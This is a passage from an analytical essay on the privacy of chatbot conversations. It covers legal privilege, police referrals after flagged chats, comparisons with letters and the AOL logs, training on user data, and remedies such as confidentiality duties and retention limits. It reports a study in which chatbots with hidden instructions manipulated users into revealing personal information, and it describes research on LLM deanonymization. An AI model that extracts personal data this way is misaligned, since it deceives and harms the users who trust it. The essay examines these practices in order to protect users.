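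Other courts have protected chats that people wrote to prepare their own lawsuits. In the same month as *Heppner*, a magistrate judge in Michigan held that the protection for preparatory work covered a litigant who had no lawyer and used ChatGPT. In June 2026, New York state judge Rhonda Fischer cancelled a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records on similar grounds, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

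In June 2025, while OpenAI was contesting the preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a broader protection that he termed "AI privilege". He wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A good argument for this is that people already tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal troubles, often because they cannot afford a professional, and they may hold back if prosecutors can read the conversations.

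Ira Robbins, a law professor whom Rakoff quotes, objects that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", and that a lawyer is a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can be disciplined. If the aim is to let people speak freely, it isn't obvious why the listener must be human. The point about duties is stronger. A doctor who refuses to testify about a patient is also barred from using the patient's secrets for the doctor's own purposes. Altman's privilege would keep the driver's chat from a court, but unless it came with similar duties, OpenAI could still train on the chat, show it to contractors and use it to choose ads.

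A privilege would also keep evidence from people with serious claims, including claims against the developer. The passenger who lost his leg would be unable to see what the driver had asked. If the privilege covered the chatbot's replies and continued after the user's death, a family that believed a chatbot had encouraged a relative's suicide might never find out what it had written. A narrower rule that protected only chats written to consult a lawyer or prepare a case would cover Curl and Kshirsagar's translator without blocking these claims.

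### Flagged conversations and the police

Safety teams can read a chat without a court's permission. Developers run software over conversations to look for misuse, and users cannot opt out through their training or deletion settings. Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and may refer it to the police if the threat is imminent. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

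In June 2025 OpenAI's automated tools and human investigators identified an account that appeared to be using ChatGPT "in furtherance of violent activities", according to the company's statement in CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026), which cites reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. They decided that the activity did not meet the company's criteria for an imminent threat, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the eighteen-year-old account holder carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

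OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack, and Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". He wants a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in early September, according to The New York Times (2026). Both groups argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it closed the account.

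Canada had not settled on a rule by the autumn. Bill C-34, a federal bill introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. An advocate quoted in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (The Canadian Press, 2026) thought its value would depend on how officials work out the details. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter. British Columbia's attorney general then asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety, but Karadeglija (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026) could not tell whether he meant the existing bill or a new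 one.

Keeping records lets reviewers read what came before an alarming message, which helps them judge whether it is a real threat, fiction or a bad joke. After an attack, the log may also be the only evidence of what the chatbot told the attacker and what the company knew. To find out how OpenAI had handled a user's conversations, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents about the shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company was contesting the order.

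In June 2025, OpenAI's staff had already read enough of its records to ban the account, but they disagreed about what to do next. The Tumbler Ridge case is therefore evidence for a clearer duty to report, and for keeping the chats of people banned for threatening violence. It gives little support to keeping everyone's chats for longer.

Reporting more people can also harm innocent users, because attackers are extremely rare. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. Suppose that 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and the software catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about a million people, of whom roughly one in 10,000 was dangerous. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the mistakes, but only by reading the private conversations of a million people who did nothing wrong. If the police acted on even 1% of those mistakes, they would visit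 10,000 innocent people. OpenAI has argued that unexpected police visits can cause distress.

A low threshold for reporting could also silence people who need to talk. Somebody frightened by their own violent thoughts might describe them to a chatbot before telling another person, and might say nothing if the conversation could be reported to the police. American therapists have faced this tension since the 1970s, when California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. But a therapist knows the patient, answers to a licensing board and usually explains the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment.

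The safety teams are harder to hold to account than the courts. Wang's and Stein's orders are public, and OpenAI could appeal them. But when a reviewer reads a flagged chat and decides that it was a novelist's research or a tasteless joke, the user may never learn that someone read it.

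## How a chatbot differs from a letter, a photograph and a search log

Judges deciding how far the law protects a chat compared it with familiar things, such as sealed letters and bank records. Warren and Brandeis reasoned the same way from letters and portraits. Whether such a comparison holds depends on who starts the exchange, who holds the record, what the holder can do with it, whether anyone can return or destroy it, and what it reveals beyond what the person said or showed.

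### Letters and commissioned portraits

Someone who writes a letter chooses the reader and can stop writing at any point. The recipient owns the paper and may keep or burn it, but the writer still has the right to forbid publication. Recipients can also give letters back, as couples sometimes did when they broke off an engagement. A recipient who does this still remembers what the letter said but can no longer show it to anyone. Letters also reveal some things by accident. A sister may notice that a cheerful letter never mentions the writer's husband, though a stranger probably wouldn't.

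Mrs Pollard, whose face ended up on a Christmas card, also began the exchange herself by asking for a sitting. Her photographer could have made himself unable to print more copies by breaking the glass negative, but prints he had already sold would have survived. A portrait can also show the sitter's age, and sometimes an illness, even if the sitter wants to hide them.

### The AOL search logs

Search engines keep a record that many users never think about. On 4 August 2006 the research division of AOL, then a large American internet company, put a file of about 20 million searches on a public website for researchers to use. UPI's *AOL snafu disrupts Georgia woman's life* (2006) reported that the searches came from 658,000 subscribers and covered two months, though they actually covered three. AOL had replaced each subscriber's name with a number, but the number stayed the same throughout,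 so anyone could read one person's searches in order.

*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two *New York Times* reporters found one of these people. Almost anyone could have searched for "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything", but No. 4417749 had also looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular housing development in the same county, and several people called Arnold. The reporters compared these clues with phone listings and found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow with three dogs. "Those are my searches," she said when a reporter read some of them to her (reprinted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, 2006). The newspaper named her with her permission.

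AOL removed the file by 7 August and apologised, but people had already made copies, which still circulate. The company's chief technology officer resigned two weeks later. AOL reportedly also dismissed the researcher who had released the data and his supervisor. Subscribers sued, and AOL settled the case in 2013.

The file also contained the worries of thousands of other people. *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) quotes searches for "depression and medical leave" and "fear that spouse contemplating cheating". Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so an insurer who had only the log might have concluded that she was seriously ill.

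*Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* (2006) concluded that search companies should not keep such data for any significant period. A company can't publish what it has already deleted. But AOL harmed Arnold by publishing her searches, and a shorter retention period would have protected her only if AOL had deleted them before the researchers made their file.

### The people who listened to Siri

Voice assistants, unlike letters and search engines, can start recording by mistake. In July 2019 the *Guardian* reported that contractors around the world were listening to recordings from Siri, Apple's assistant, and grading its responses, noting, for example, whether the user had meant to activate it. One contractor told the newspaper that accidental recordings had captured doctors talking with patients, business deals and couples having sex, and that the recordings came with location and contact details.

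Apple replied that it used less than 1% of daily activations for this purpose and did not link them to users' Apple IDs. Its consumer privacy documents had not explicitly mentioned human listeners. Apple suspended the programme within days and apologised in late August, promising to keep audio only from users who opted in and to let only its own employees listen. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

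Most of this would be familiar to a ChatGPT user whose chats a contractor may grade, except that Siri's users had sometimes not said anything to Siri. Chatbots are also starting to collect more than what users tell them. An AI-generated summary on an OECD site, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns*, describes an optional feature on Apple computers that logs what a user does in other applications and on websites, to give ChatGPT more context. Once a user switches it on, the software records things that the user never chose to tell it.

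The table compares the four older technologies with a chatbot.

| | Who starts the exchange | Who holds the record | What the holder can do with it | Return or destruction | What it reveals beyond the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | The writer | The recipient | Read it and keep it, but not publish it | The recipient can return or burn it | The writer's mood, to someone who knows the writer |
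| Commissioned portrait | The customer | The photographer, who keeps the negative | Print more copies, unless a court forbids it | The photographer can break the negative, but sold prints remain | Age, sometimes health |
| Search log | The user | The search company | Analyse it, target ads, release it | The company can delete its own log, but not copies that others made | Home town, worries, sometimes a name |
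| Voice assistant | The user, or a false trigger | The company | Transcribe it, let people listen | The company can delete the recording | The voice, and whoever else is in the room |
| Chatbot | The user, though the system may then steer | The developer | Analyse it, let people read it, train a model on it | The developer can delete the log, but the user cannot withdraw an unlinked training copy or its effect on the weights | Traits that software infers from topics and wording |

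### Where the comparison holds

The old cases fit well when a company misuses something a customer gave it for a particular job. Warren and Brandeis cited *Pollard* and also *Tuck v. Priester* (1887), in which the owners of a picture hired a man to make a set number of copies. He made extra copies for himself and offered them for sale at a lower price. The judges disagreed about copyright but held unanimously that he had broken his contract. The bus driver who asked ChatGPT about her seizure could make a similar complaint about training.

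The comparison also holds when a record becomes public. In December 2025 Anthropic released transcripts of interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted with 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) quotes the interviewer assuring one group of participants that what they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Participants had consented to the release, and Anthropic had removed some details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent that could search the web to try to identify 33 of the scientists interviewed. By their own manual check, it still correctly named nine, though they caution that nobody can fully verify the number.

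In both Arnold's case and this one, someone had removed the names and assumed that the rest was safe to publish. The remedy would be the same for her and for the scientists, which is not to release the file, and the law of 1890 already provided a way to forbid a publication.

### How much people disclose, and why

Estimates of how much people disclose to chatbots depend on what researchers count. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used a commercial detector to look for identifying details in conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. It found such details in over 70% of queries, even though the curators had already tried to remove them. That figure overstates self-disclosure, because the detector counted the names of organisations and fictional characters. Almost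 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive subject that the detector was not built to find, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

Complete chat histories give a better picture of what people tell chatbots. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. They found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. Of these, a quarter were about work or education, and another 12% were about the writer's mood, personality or state of mind. People seldom stated their age or gender.

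In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who had obtained their data from OpenAI through the GDPR's right of access. Personal data appeared in 35% of all their conversations and in about half of those about health. In the early months, 60% to 70% of participants disclosed something personal, and later more than 90% did. Each participant had at least 100 conversations, so they were heavier users than most.

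A chatbot replies within seconds, often with a question or an offer to do more, whereas a letter writer has to wait for the reader to reply and AOL's search engine returned a list of links. In the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, ChatGPT tried to steer the conversation in this way in about 43% of exchanges, and users went along in 18%. The share of conversations in which a user accepted at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% after OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model in May 2024.

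Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of the conversations in which they followed a suggestion and about 40% of those in which they rejected every suggestion. They also disclosed more when ChatGPT's reply sounded human, for example by expressing sympathy (26% of exchanges, compared with 20%). Neither difference proves that the replies caused the disclosure. Longer conversations give users more chances both to follow a suggestion and to disclose something, and a user who mentions a death in the family will naturally get a sympathetic reply.

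Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, some of which had hidden instructions to ask for personal information. More than 90% of the people who talked to these chatbots disclosed some, compared with 24% of those who got an optional form. People disclosed almost none to the chatbots without such instructions.

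So whether a chatbot extracts secrets depends a lot on how the company has set it up. The blunter chatbots obtained the most information but made people uneasy, and some participants gave false names. Those that offered sympathy and stories of other people's experiences obtained less. But participants trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots and were no more likely to report lying to them, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

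Follow-up questions are often useful. ChatGPT could give the driver better advice if it asked which country she works in and whether she takes medication. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) reports that 33 participants said the conversational format and follow-up questions had helped them answer. One participant preferred telling sensitive things to a chatbot because "it feels less judgmental and more private". It may well be less judgmental, but whether it is more private depends on the company's retention and training policies, which users can't see in the conversation.

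People may disclose more to a chatbot when they speak to it. Karnam and colleagues classified 35% of spoken exchanges as treating ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 14% of other exchanges, and people disclosed more in companion conversations than when they used ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser. But people who want company may also be more likely to speak.

The letter-writer had control partly because no one replied while she wrote, so she could reread a page and tear it up. The driver decides what to disclose one message at a time, as she responds to a chatbot whose tone and tendency to ask questions OpenAI has shaped. She can still refuse to answer its questions, though she doesn't choose them.

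### An ability in place of a copy

The older cases all involved objects or files. A court could order someone to hand over a letter or stop selling a print, and it could check whether the person had obeyed. The AOL file can no longer be withdrawn, but people who have copies could delete them, and anyone can open a copy and look for No. 4417749.

Training a model on the driver's conversation and many others, by contrast, may make it slightly better at answering worried people's questions about work and illness. Everyone who uses the model benefits, and the driver cannot take back any part of the improvement.

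The ability can also spread beyond the company that received the conversation, since developers sometimes train a model on another model's output, a practice called distillation. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which company's AI had written a text. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. The researchers suggest distillation as a possible explanation. If they are right, some of what Claude learned from its users could now be in a model whose developer never saw their chats, and a deletion request to Anthropic would not affect that model.

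The driver cannot recover what she contributed to training, but the abilities a model gains from it usually reveal much less about her than a record would. Although models do memorise some passages, a thief would learn far more about her from her conversation log than from the weights. Training therefore reduces her control more than her secrecy, which is why rules against publication do so little for her.

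### What software infers

An attentive reader could always learn more from a letter than its writer intended. Software can now make such inferences from a whole archive. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), researchers built a web application that inferred a participant's personality, values, routines, family relationships and goals from up to 100 of their recent ChatGPT conversations.

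Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which their participants had explicitly described themselves, then had an open model from Meta guess each person's age bracket, gender and country from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both accuracy and completeness. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Some of the guesses were easy, since a participant who wrote in Portuguese was probably Brazilian.

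The mistakes followed stereotypes. The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. It mistook about half of the Pakistani users for other nationalities, often American or British, and recognised none of the 59 people aged 45 or over as being in that age group. Such guesses expose people who fit the stereotypes to accurate profiling and may bring others ads or prices meant for a different kind of person. Users can ask a company to correct a wrong date of birth, but they can hardly contest a guess that the company never shows them.

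Chats and searches reveal different things about the same person. For 212 Indian participants, Zaman and Garimella had Google and YouTube histories as well as ChatGPT conversations. The ChatGPT conversations were the best source for guessing age, education and voting preference, but Google searches were better for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. A company that holds both chats and searches can therefore learn more about a person than it could from either alone.

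*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) examined single conversations in which Claude played users based on real health-survey profiles, with instructions to treat personal details as private. From each conversation, another model could infer 33% to 41% of the 21 facts in the profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time. Short conversations exposed about as much as long ones. This design protected real patients, but the figures may reflect how models imagine distressed people as much as how distressed people write.

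Some models can identify who wrote an anonymous text. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews that researchers had written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names. The model correctly named the author of 55% of the roughly 15,000 reviews without web access or a list of candidates. It also named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so anyone relying on those answers would accuse the wrong author about one time in eight.

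These results depend on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. When the researchers ran the Reddit test five times, the model was right every time on 93% of the comments by users it rated most familiar, but on 0.4% of those by users it rated completely unfamiliar. If the driver has never published anything, a model is very unlikely to name her from her style. A colleague who has run a blog about buses for ten years is much easier to recognise, and deleting the blog would not remove it from the weights of existing models.

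A developer can reconnect a conversation with its author more directly, because it may hold other conversations under the person's name. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this with real chats in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* Their software matched at least one anonymous conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of a larger group of general users. At that setting, it also wrongly matched up to 10% of people outside the known group. Rewriting the messages to hide personal style made almost no difference.

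A real developer would have millions of accounts to search, making correct matches harder to find and false ones more common. The link between the driver's account and the training copy may be too uncertain for OpenAI to delete the copy at her request, but still strong enough for someone determined to guess that she wrote it. OpenAI has promised not to try this, but it could happen unintentionally. *AgentDoxx* (2026) cites research in which models inferred people's identities during ordinary analysis without being told to.

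### Doctors and editors learn from people too

A developer could reply that none of this is new. A neurologist gets better at recognising seizures by treating people who have them, and an editor develops judgement by reading manuscripts the magazine never prints. Nobody thinks a former patient can demand that the neurologist forget her. Neurologists also earn a living from what they have learned, so OpenAI's profit does not distinguish the two cases.

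This reply is right about general lessons. If nobody can trace what a model has learned to any one chat, it is hard to see how learning it wronged anyone. The law makes a similar allowance for former employees, who may generally use the skills they acquired at a company but not its trade secrets.

It is also partly right about inference. An editor can recognise a regular contributor's style, and a good detective could have found Thelma Arnold without a computer. Lermen and colleagues say that their agents mostly used clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that the main change is the cost. Their agent correctly identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, for $1 to $4 per attempt. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, which the researchers then hid, so they were easier to find than people who take care to stay anonymous. At that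 price, an attempt on everyone in the AOL file would cost between about $660,000 and $2.6 million. The *Times* looked for a few people, but a large company or a government could afford to look for all of them, and a jealous former partner could afford to look for one.

The comparison fails because ChatGPT can advise the driver without learning from her, whereas a neurologist treats her and learns from her with the same brain and cannot separate the two. ChatGPT's weights do not change while it answers, and it would give her the same advice if OpenAI never trained on the conversation. Training is a separate step that the company chooses to take later, using a copy it made for that purpose.

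The closer medical parallel is therefore a neurologist who uses former patients' files to write a textbook. Doctors do this, and medicine benefits. But they normally ask a patient before publishing her case, and research on records usually needs either the patients' consent or an ethics committee's approval. An editor who copied rejected manuscripts to build a writing course would also have to explain why that was acceptable, and saying that he would have learned from them anyway would be a weak justification.

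## Protections that do not depend on the user's choice

If a patient tells her neurologist about a seizure, the neurologist must keep it secret whether or not she asks, and the hospital must guard her file under rules she has probably never read. Chatbot users have much less protection of this sort. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have proposed several ways to give them more, even if they never open the settings menu.

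### Breach of confidence

English and American judges enforced duties of confidence long before 1890. Richards and Solove (2007), in *Privacy's Other Path*, argue that Warren and Brandeis steered existing privacy law away from those duties and towards protecting individuals from exposure by strangers. English judges repeatedly declined to adopt the American privacy torts. Starting from *Prince Albert v. Strange*, a case Warren and Brandeis also relied on, they developed a claim for breach of confidence, which protects what people tell others because they trust them.

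*Coco v. Clark* (1969), in which the inventor of a moped engine sued a manufacturer that had learned his design ideas during failed negotiations, set out the usual form of the claim. The information must have "the necessary quality of confidence about it", the recipient must have received it in circumstances that create an obligation of confidence, and the recipient must have used it without authority, to the detriment of the person who gave it.

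The driver could probably show most of this. English courts have long treated medical details as confidential. According to Richards and Solove, an obligation generally arises whenever one person gives another information for a limited purpose, which is close to the reasoning in Mrs Pollard's case. The claim covers use as well as disclosure, so it could apply to training. Detriment would be harder to show, since the driver has suffered no loss she could quantify. But courts have avoided defining how much harm a claimant needs, and one judge suggested that the breach itself may be enough.

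The relationship need not be professional. English judges have held a friend and, in 1997, a lover liable for passing secrets to newspapers. The judge in the 1997 case said information about an affair was "for the relationship and not for a wider purpose". A chatbot user could likewise complain that a conversation had been used for a wider purpose.

American courts have been less receptive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' data to the federal government despite its privacy policy. A court in Minnesota rejected the passengers' privacy claim, partly because they had given the airline their details voluntarily and partly because the airline had disclosed them to one agency, not to the public. Richards and Solove argue that breach of confidence would have suited the case better because neither point would have decided it. The court would have had to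 consider what passengers could expect of an airline they trusted with their details.

Under this approach, OpenAI could use the driver's question to answer her, keep it in her history and check it for abuse, but would need her actual permission to train on it or use it to choose ads. The approach is vulnerable because a user who consents has no claim, and the developer writes the terms. If a clause about improving the service counts as permission, a duty of confidence protects her no more than the settings menu does. To prevent this, judges would have to rely on what an ordinary user would have understood when typing the message and disregard terms that contradict that understanding.

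The claim also gives little protection to the colleague whose heart condition she mentioned. If he told her in confidence, English law can bind a third party who knows the information was confidential, but a company that receives millions of messages a day does not know which of them repeat someone else's secret.

### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary manages something valuable for another person, as a trustee manages an orphan's money, and may not use it against that person's interests. Lawyers, doctors and accountants already owe such duties over what their clients tell them. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) proposed that online companies owe similar duties over their users' personal information. Under his proposal, a company could not use that information against its users, even if its terms of service did not promise this.

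The First Amendment often protects a stranger who publishes true facts about someone, but a lawyer has no general right to reveal a client's secrets. Jack Balkin, who teaches constitutional law at Yale, developed this point in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015). He also suggested that police should need a warrant, or at least a very good reason, to obtain sensitive information from an information fiduciary, which would narrow the third-party doctrine. He thought a fiduciary's duties should match its service and the dependence it creates, so a search engine would owe less than a psychotherapist. By that standard, a chatbot that people consult about their illnesses would have duties closer to a therapist's than most websites would. Balkin later added that the duties should bind anyone to whom the company passes the data, which would cover the contractors who grade chats.

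In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Woodrow Hartzog how Congress could stop developers of large language models from exploiting users' data. Hartzog (2023), replying with Neil Richards and Ryan Durrie, predicted that transparency and consent rules would fail, and recommended a duty of loyalty under which "people are protected regardless of what they choose". The three proposed that lawmakers start with a general ban, and pointed to a bipartisan 2023 Senate bill that would have forbidden companies to process personal data or design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person". Lawmakers would then add stricter rules where companies are most tempted to serve themselves. Marketing based on health data would get a strict rule, and biomedical research in the public interest a looser one.

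Choosing ads based on the driver's question about her seizure would probably break such a rule. So would a chatbot that feigned sympathy to draw out personal details, as some of those in Zhan and colleagues' experiment did, because the ban covers design as well as data. Training on her message is harder to judge. She loses very little by it and gets a slightly better chatbot, so a court might find no substantial conflict with her interests. Keeping a recognisable copy of her message for years is easier to challenge, since she gets nothing from it and bears the risk of a leak.

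The duty is also vague about what loyalty means. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) acknowledges the question of whether it means obeying people or deciding what is best for them. Under the first meaning, a loyal developer would train on the chats of anyone who asked it to, while under the second it might refuse. Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, answer critics who call such duties unnecessary, unworkable, too individualistic and too vague. An equally general duty of loyalty works in company law, though judges have had centuries to fill in the details.

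Lina Khan and David Pozen, both then at Columbia Law School, had more basic doubts. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), they feared that the idea "invites an enervating complacency" about the power of large platforms. *Symposium*, a blog post summarising their objections, takes Facebook as its example. Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users, and its revenue comes from advertisers. Facebook does not need its users' data to connect them with their friends, whereas doctors must know intimate things to treat a patient. Surveys also found that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits, so they could hardly have agreed to the terms of the relationship.

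Some of these objections apply less to chatbots. ChatGPT gives individual advice and cannot advise the driver without knowing about the seizure, so in that respect it is more like a doctor than Facebook is. Many of its users pay for it, which gives OpenAI a reason to please them, though the objection about advertisers still applies to plans that carry ads. On directors' duties, Andrew Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance) that the critics mischaracterise corporate law, and that fiduciary duties have adapted to other businesses, such as asset management. In any case, directors may not break a statute to enrich shareholders. The objection about power still applies, because even a perfectly loyal OpenAI would hold the conversations of more than a billion people, and a thief, a government or a future owner would owe them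 no loyalty.

### The same words in a new setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out her theory of contextual integrity in 2004 and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). It starts with the movement of information between people rather than the duties of one party. A transfer is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information arose, as when a patient tells a nurse about a symptom and the nurse tells the doctor. Describing a transfer requires naming its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. The table lists these for the driver's question.

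| | When ChatGPT answers | When OpenAI trains on the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The driver | OpenAI, which copies the text from its log |
| Recipient | The software that writes the answer | OpenAI's training systems, sometimes contractors, and indirectly everyone who uses the model |
| Subject | The driver, and any colleague she mentions | The same people, without an account name |
| Type of information | A health problem and a worry about a job | The same words, as an example of what people ask |
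| Terms | In return for advice | To improve OpenAI's models, unless she has refused |

The words and the people they describe stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms all change. This explains why the driver can be content for the software to process her question and still object to its use in training, without having to show that anyone read it. Theories of access and control struggle to explain this.

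It is less clear which norms apply. The strict rules for research on patients' records should apply if the conversation is like a medical consultation, but the norms are much looser if it is like a web search. People have used ChatGPT only since late 2022, and the companies' own defaults have shaped what users expect. If medical and commercial settings were strictly divided, we would also expect people to care whether a hospital or a technology company receives their data, but the Americans whom Tran and colleagues surveyed hardly did.

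Nissenbaum also allows that a new practice may be better than the old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting. One purpose of medicine is to give better advice to everyone with epilepsy, and a developer could fairly appeal to it. The theory can be used to identify what has to be justified, but people can still disagree about whether the justification succeeds.

A developer that took Warren and Brandeis's theory seriously would sort conversations by subject and leave those about health, law or family out of training, whatever the user's settings. Meta says it already does something similar for ads. The sorting software would make mistakes, some of them serious, because a conversation that starts with a question about bus timetables can turn into a confession.

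### Less data, for less time

Legislators have mostly preferred rules that an inspector can check. Besides purpose limitation, these include data minimisation, which restricts a company to the data its purpose requires, and retention limits, which set a date for deletion. King and colleagues warn that the demand for new training text may lead developers to undermine data minimisation and purpose limitation. They describe how OpenAI let search engines index conversations that users had shared with others, then withdrew the feature after a public backlash. Users who send a friend a link to a conversation have not chosen to make it public.

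A company can weaken these rules by defining its purpose broadly. A developer does not need the driver's conversation once she has finished with it if its purpose is only to answer questions, but it can argue that developing better AI requires all the conversations it can get. California's rule that the use of data must be proportionate to its purpose leaves room for this argument. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, leaves less room for it. The act limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for a specific product or service that the consumer requested, and forbids a business to process sensitive data, even if the consumer agrees, unless this is strictly necessary to provide that product or service.

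A developer would have trouble arguing that training on the driver's question was strictly necessary to provide an answer she had already received. It could argue that her question is not "health data" under the Act, whose definition covers data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, or that the Act does not cover the de-identified copy. If either argument succeeded, the Maryland rule would give her little protection beyond what she already had.

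In 2025 Utah passed a law that bars suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling users' messages or sharing them with third parties, with limited exceptions. Suppliers also may not use the messages to choose ads for those users. The law applies to chatbots that present themselves as offering something like therapy, so it would reach few of the conversations about mental health that people have with ChatGPT. It also does not stop the supplier from training on the messages itself.

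The Federal Trade Commission amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply. An online service may no longer keep the personal information of a child under thirteen indefinitely, and must have a written policy on when it will delete that information. The Commission also stated that giving a child's data to others to train AI is not integral to a service and requires separate consent from a parent. A service that admits children under thirteen, as Gemini now does, must meet these requirements regardless of what the child chooses.

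Retention limits do the most for people who never think about privacy. If, for illustration, a stored log has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being opened each month, the chance that somebody opens it is about 6% if it is kept for five years and 0.1% if it is kept for 30 days. But exceptions can undo the limit. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* applied the company's five-year retention period to any feedback users sent about Claude's replies, which someone reporting a bad answer may not expect. Court orders can also suspend a limit, as happened to OpenAI in the *New York Times* case.

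### Systems that cannot keep the conversation

A company can break a rule about deletion, or a judge can order it to stop deleting, but it cannot hand over conversations it never stored. OpenAI and Anthropic offer "zero data retention" to some business customers who apply for it, which means the company does not keep the text after processing a request. When the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its logs in 2025, the company said customers with this arrangement were unaffected. Ordinary users have nothing equivalent, since even a temporary chat can remain for 30 days.

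Processing a message on the user's own phone or computer goes further, because the message never leaves the device. The user then does not have to trust a developer's promise, although anyone who gets hold of the device may find the conversation there. Models that fit on a phone are much weaker than those that run in a data centre. A bus driver who asks whether she must report a seizure might get worse advice from a weaker model, and that could harm her more than the risk to her privacy.

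Confidential computing aims to let people use a large model on a developer's server with some of the privacy of running a model on their phone. The server runs the model inside a protected area of the chip, which keeps the data encrypted in memory so that the operator's staff cannot read them. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement from the chip about which software is running, and it sends nothing if that software does not match a published version. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, a system with similar aims, in 2024, and Google announced its own, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

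The user still has to trust the chip and the software. The chip confirms only which program is running, so a published program that saves conversations would still pass the check. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which could extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD chips. It required less than $1,000 of equipment and physical access to the server, which a data centre's operator has. Confidential computing therefore protects the driver well against curious employees but much less well against a company determined to cheat.

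Developers also want to know what people use their systems for, and they can learn much of this without anyone reading a chat. In Clio, a tool Anthropic described in December 2024, Claude summarises each conversation with instructions to leave out personal details. The software groups similar summaries, Claude describes each group, and the tool drops any group with too few users. A final check looks for descriptions that could identify someone. An analyst might never see the driver's question but still learn that many people ask about epilepsy and work.

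Clio relies on a language model to follow its instructions and on thresholds that Anthropic chose, so nobody can calculate how much it might reveal about one person. Google researchers responded in 2025 with Urania, a similar tool that uses differential privacy to give a mathematical guarantee. Developers can also apply differential privacy to training.

### Differential privacy

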